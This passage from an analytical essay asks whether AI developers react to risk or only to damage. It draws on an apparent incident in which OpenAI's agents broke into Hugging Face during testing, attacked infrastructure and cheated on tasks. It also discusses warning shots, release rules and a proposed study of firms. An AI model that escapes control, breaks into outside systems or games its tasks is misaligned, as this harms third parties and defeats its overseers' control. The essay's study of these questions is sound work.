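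Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is. The company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But it made the decision after finding break-ins by its own models that summer. Even if no single incident caused the delay, the earlier damage may have raised the standard the company set for itself.

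Damage probably influences AI developers more than warnings do when they have no rule for responding to the warning. This is much less certain when they have a clear rule and someone with the authority to apply it. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a company, or even its direction, since damage made players more careful in one game and less careful in another.

### Neglecting rare losses

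A company would neglect the risk of a rare disaster if the people who approve releases relied mainly on their memory of earlier releases. After dozens of uneventful releases, a test report that mentions a small chance of catastrophe would seem inconsistent with their experience. Expertise alone does not prevent this, since the engineers and managers who accepted O-ring damage on the space shuttle had test data and held long technical discussions.

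AI developers have one big advantage over NASA because they can run a model thousands of times before release. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. A team that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly see it, usually about ten times. People are much less likely to ignore a rare event when they have seen it repeatedly.

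However, the tests must resemble the conditions that produce the harm. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Suppose a model attacks in half of all runs without those protections, and in one run in 200 with them. A team that tested only the protected version, in 50 runs, would have about a 78% chance of seeing no attacks. Testing without protections reveals far more, but it is also riskier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests with reduced safeguards.

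Repeated testing also cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought to test for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A company that estimates risk from its own incidents counts only the first group.

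A developer that estimates its expected losses from its own history can greatly underestimate them. In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues use, total losses are the sum of the losses from events that arrive at random, so the expected loss per year is the average number of events times the average loss per event. A developer with two incidents a year, costing $1 million each, would estimate $2 million a year. If there is also a 1-in-500 chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, that adds $20 million to the expected loss, and the developer's estimate would be only about a tenth of the correct figure.

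Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how expensive each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme specified a street corner in Atlanta, the size of a car bomb and a quantity of radioactive caesium, and asked insurers what they would have to pay. The method might help executives take seriously an event they have not seen. But the probabilities would still be guesses, and participants in the rare-loss experiments often took a risk even though they had overestimated it.

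Not all staff at AI companies neglect rare disasters. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees may not be the ones who approve releases, and they may consider a disaster likely rather than rare.

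Many experiments have found that individuals often neglect rare losses when they judge from experience. It is much less certain that AI companies do the same. They are most likely to do so with dangers that their test programmes don't cover, where the only evidence is a lack of bad news.

### Matching a rival's risky moves

Players in the race experiment saw every choice their rival made. An AI developer sees when a competitor releases a model, but usually not which tests the competitor skipped or how long it spent on the rest. If executives match what they can see, they will match the competitor's speed, and they may cut safety work to do it without knowing whether the competitor has done the same.

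Companies also have more than one competitor. Suppose each competitor has a 30% chance of making a risky move in a given quarter, independently of the others. A firm with one competitor would see such a move in 30% of quarters, but a firm with four would see at least one in 76%. If a firm responds to its boldest competitor, having more competitors increases risk even if no company has become more reckless.

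Developers' statements suggest they feel this pressure. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that if the most careful developer stopped alone, it would drop out of the race and lose its influence over the others.

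These statements are also convenient for the companies, because pressure from rivals can excuse their decisions as well as explain them. Investors also did not visibly punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Test teams can't do much about this mechanism, because a firm may know the risk and still go ahead to avoid falling behind its competitors. A rule that binds every competitor could work better. Amodei has suggested that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted its own experimental 14-day wait. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls the wider plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies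 can afford and small ones cannot. That is a real drawback, though a rule limited to the most powerful models would spare most small firms.

Outside evaluators could also help by showing each company that the others are keeping their promises, but they need good access to do so. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that METR and Redwood Research had only limited records for their review of the break-in, and that their data did not cover one attack.

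It is reasonable to believe that competition makes AI developers move faster. The experiment adds only a little support, because its evidence that players match their rivals is a correlation found after the main predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players who began with an Unsafe choice tended to make more Unsafe choices later, so habit may explain some of the apparent matching. Developers can also match a rival's caution. For example, Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

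### The dispute over warning shots

Some people expect a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to frighten companies and governments into enough caution to prevent a much larger one. This is a hopeful version of the idea that firms respond mainly to damage. It can work only if the early damage is survivable and the response covers the later danger as well as the one that has just appeared.

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that dangerous AI would seem fine until it was too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption has weakened, because AI abilities have proved uneven and rapid leaps in capability now look less likely. A system that is good at hacking but bad at judging when to stop may fail in public long before any system could cause an irreversible disaster. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description. OpenAI called it a warning shot and paused some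 of its training in response.

Sceptics reply that learning from an accident requires knowing what caused it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable causes to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. The If Anyone Builds It page *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies a book arguing for a halt to the development of superintelligence, contrasts this with how AI developers respond when a model misbehaves. It says they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

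OpenAI investigated the break-in more thoroughly than that description suggests. It identified several kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating on tasks and refusing to give up on impossible ones, and measured how two of them had grown during training. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These findings help show when such behaviour occurs, but OpenAI is still some way from knowing which part of a system failed, which the Apollo engineers did know.

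The most serious objection is that small harms may teach little about different, larger ones. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning has to come from a weaker system. People may learn the wrong lesson from that warning. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers could argue that the world needs more powerful AI to defend itself.

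An incident is stronger evidence of a larger danger when it would have been unlikely without that danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that much more capable AI would escape human control, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be 80% likely if that were true. The break-in should raise their estimate to only about 13% if it would have been 60% likely even if that were false, but to about 47% if it would have been just 10% likely.

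Much of the public argument about the Hugging Face break-in was in effect about that second probability. KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and took the break-in as a reason not to make models smarter. The computer scientist John Thickstun was less alarmed and noted that the same abilities help defenders. In October, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly. If so, the break-in is better evidence about careless testing than about AI in general. Lawfare adds that alarming stories can also advertise a company's technology, which gives sceptics another reason to discount them.

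Even a terrible event may not lead people to prevent the next one. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. The essay argues that an effective warning about AI would have to come early enough, be sudden, surprising and hard to ignore, and be clearly due to AI. It would also have to turn people against further AI development rather than make them want more.

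The Hugging Face break-in only partly met those standards. It was sudden and plainly due to AI, but the public barely felt it. Booth notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the immediate consequences were limited and could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical seriousness. A 2021 attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to petrol shortages and drew in the White House, while more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid left little lasting impression outside the security community.

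In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, the United States had a voluntary accord with AI companies but no new law. Eleven weeks is too short to conclude that governments will never act. The United States took more than a year to set up its aviation reporting system after the TWA crash of 1974.

People on both sides of the dispute think preparation matters. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who already wanted a ban were ready to use the opportunity.

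The events of 2026 suggest that a limited incident can make the companies involved repair the weaknesses that caused it and look for similar ones. There is little reason yet to expect the broader benefit people hope for from a warning shot, which is protection from a larger failure with a different cause. Companies could even become better at preventing small, embarrassing incidents, which would end the warnings without reducing the risk of a large failure.

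### A study inside AI firms

Researchers could measure directly whether developers respond to risk or to damage if several companies gave them access. They would first need a complete list of warnings, including those that staff dismissed. Each time staff found a concern through a test or monitor, they would record its severity, the evidence and the planned next step before anyone knew the outcome. Companies would also give the researchers their planned training and release dates in advance, so that outsiders could verify a delay like Anthropic's.

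Researchers could run an experiment in which staff agree to receive realistic simulated alerts mixed in with genuine ones, much as some companies already send their staff fake phishing emails. Every simulated alert would describe the same fault and the same estimated probability of harm. A randomly chosen half would add that the fault had already injured someone at an imaginary company, and the other half would say that testers had found it before anyone was hurt. The researchers would compare how many people stopped the activity, how quickly they stopped it, and how far up the company they reported the fault.

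The extra sentence would have to leave the stated probability unchanged, because otherwise staff might reasonably treat the injury as new information about the risk. The researchers would need about 93 independent drills in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people who stop. A few large developers could run that many within a year. Other drills could vary how late staff learn the result of their decision, or whether they hear that a competitor has carried on.

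Drills can't show what people do when stopping would cost the company money, so the researchers would also need to study real decisions. They could compare what the company did when test results were just above a threshold set in advance with what it did when they were just below. The risks would be almost the same, so a large difference would probably be due to the threshold. The researchers would also have to check whether unusually many results fell just short of the threshold, which could mean that staff had adjusted the tests to avoid reaching it.

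No part of the study should withhold a real warning or safeguard from anyone. Staff who know that researchers are watching may behave more carefully than usual. Following them for several years would help, since people find it hard to keep up unusual behaviour for that long. The companies that volunteer may also be the most careful ones.

METR has already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access" at AI companies. Evaluators with that access could collect most of this evidence as part of their normal work, but they would need the right to publish results that a company disliked. The most important decisions, such as whether to train a much more powerful model, would still be too few for statistical analysis. The best available evidence about those decisions would be a dated record of what the executives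 knew and which alternatives they rejected.
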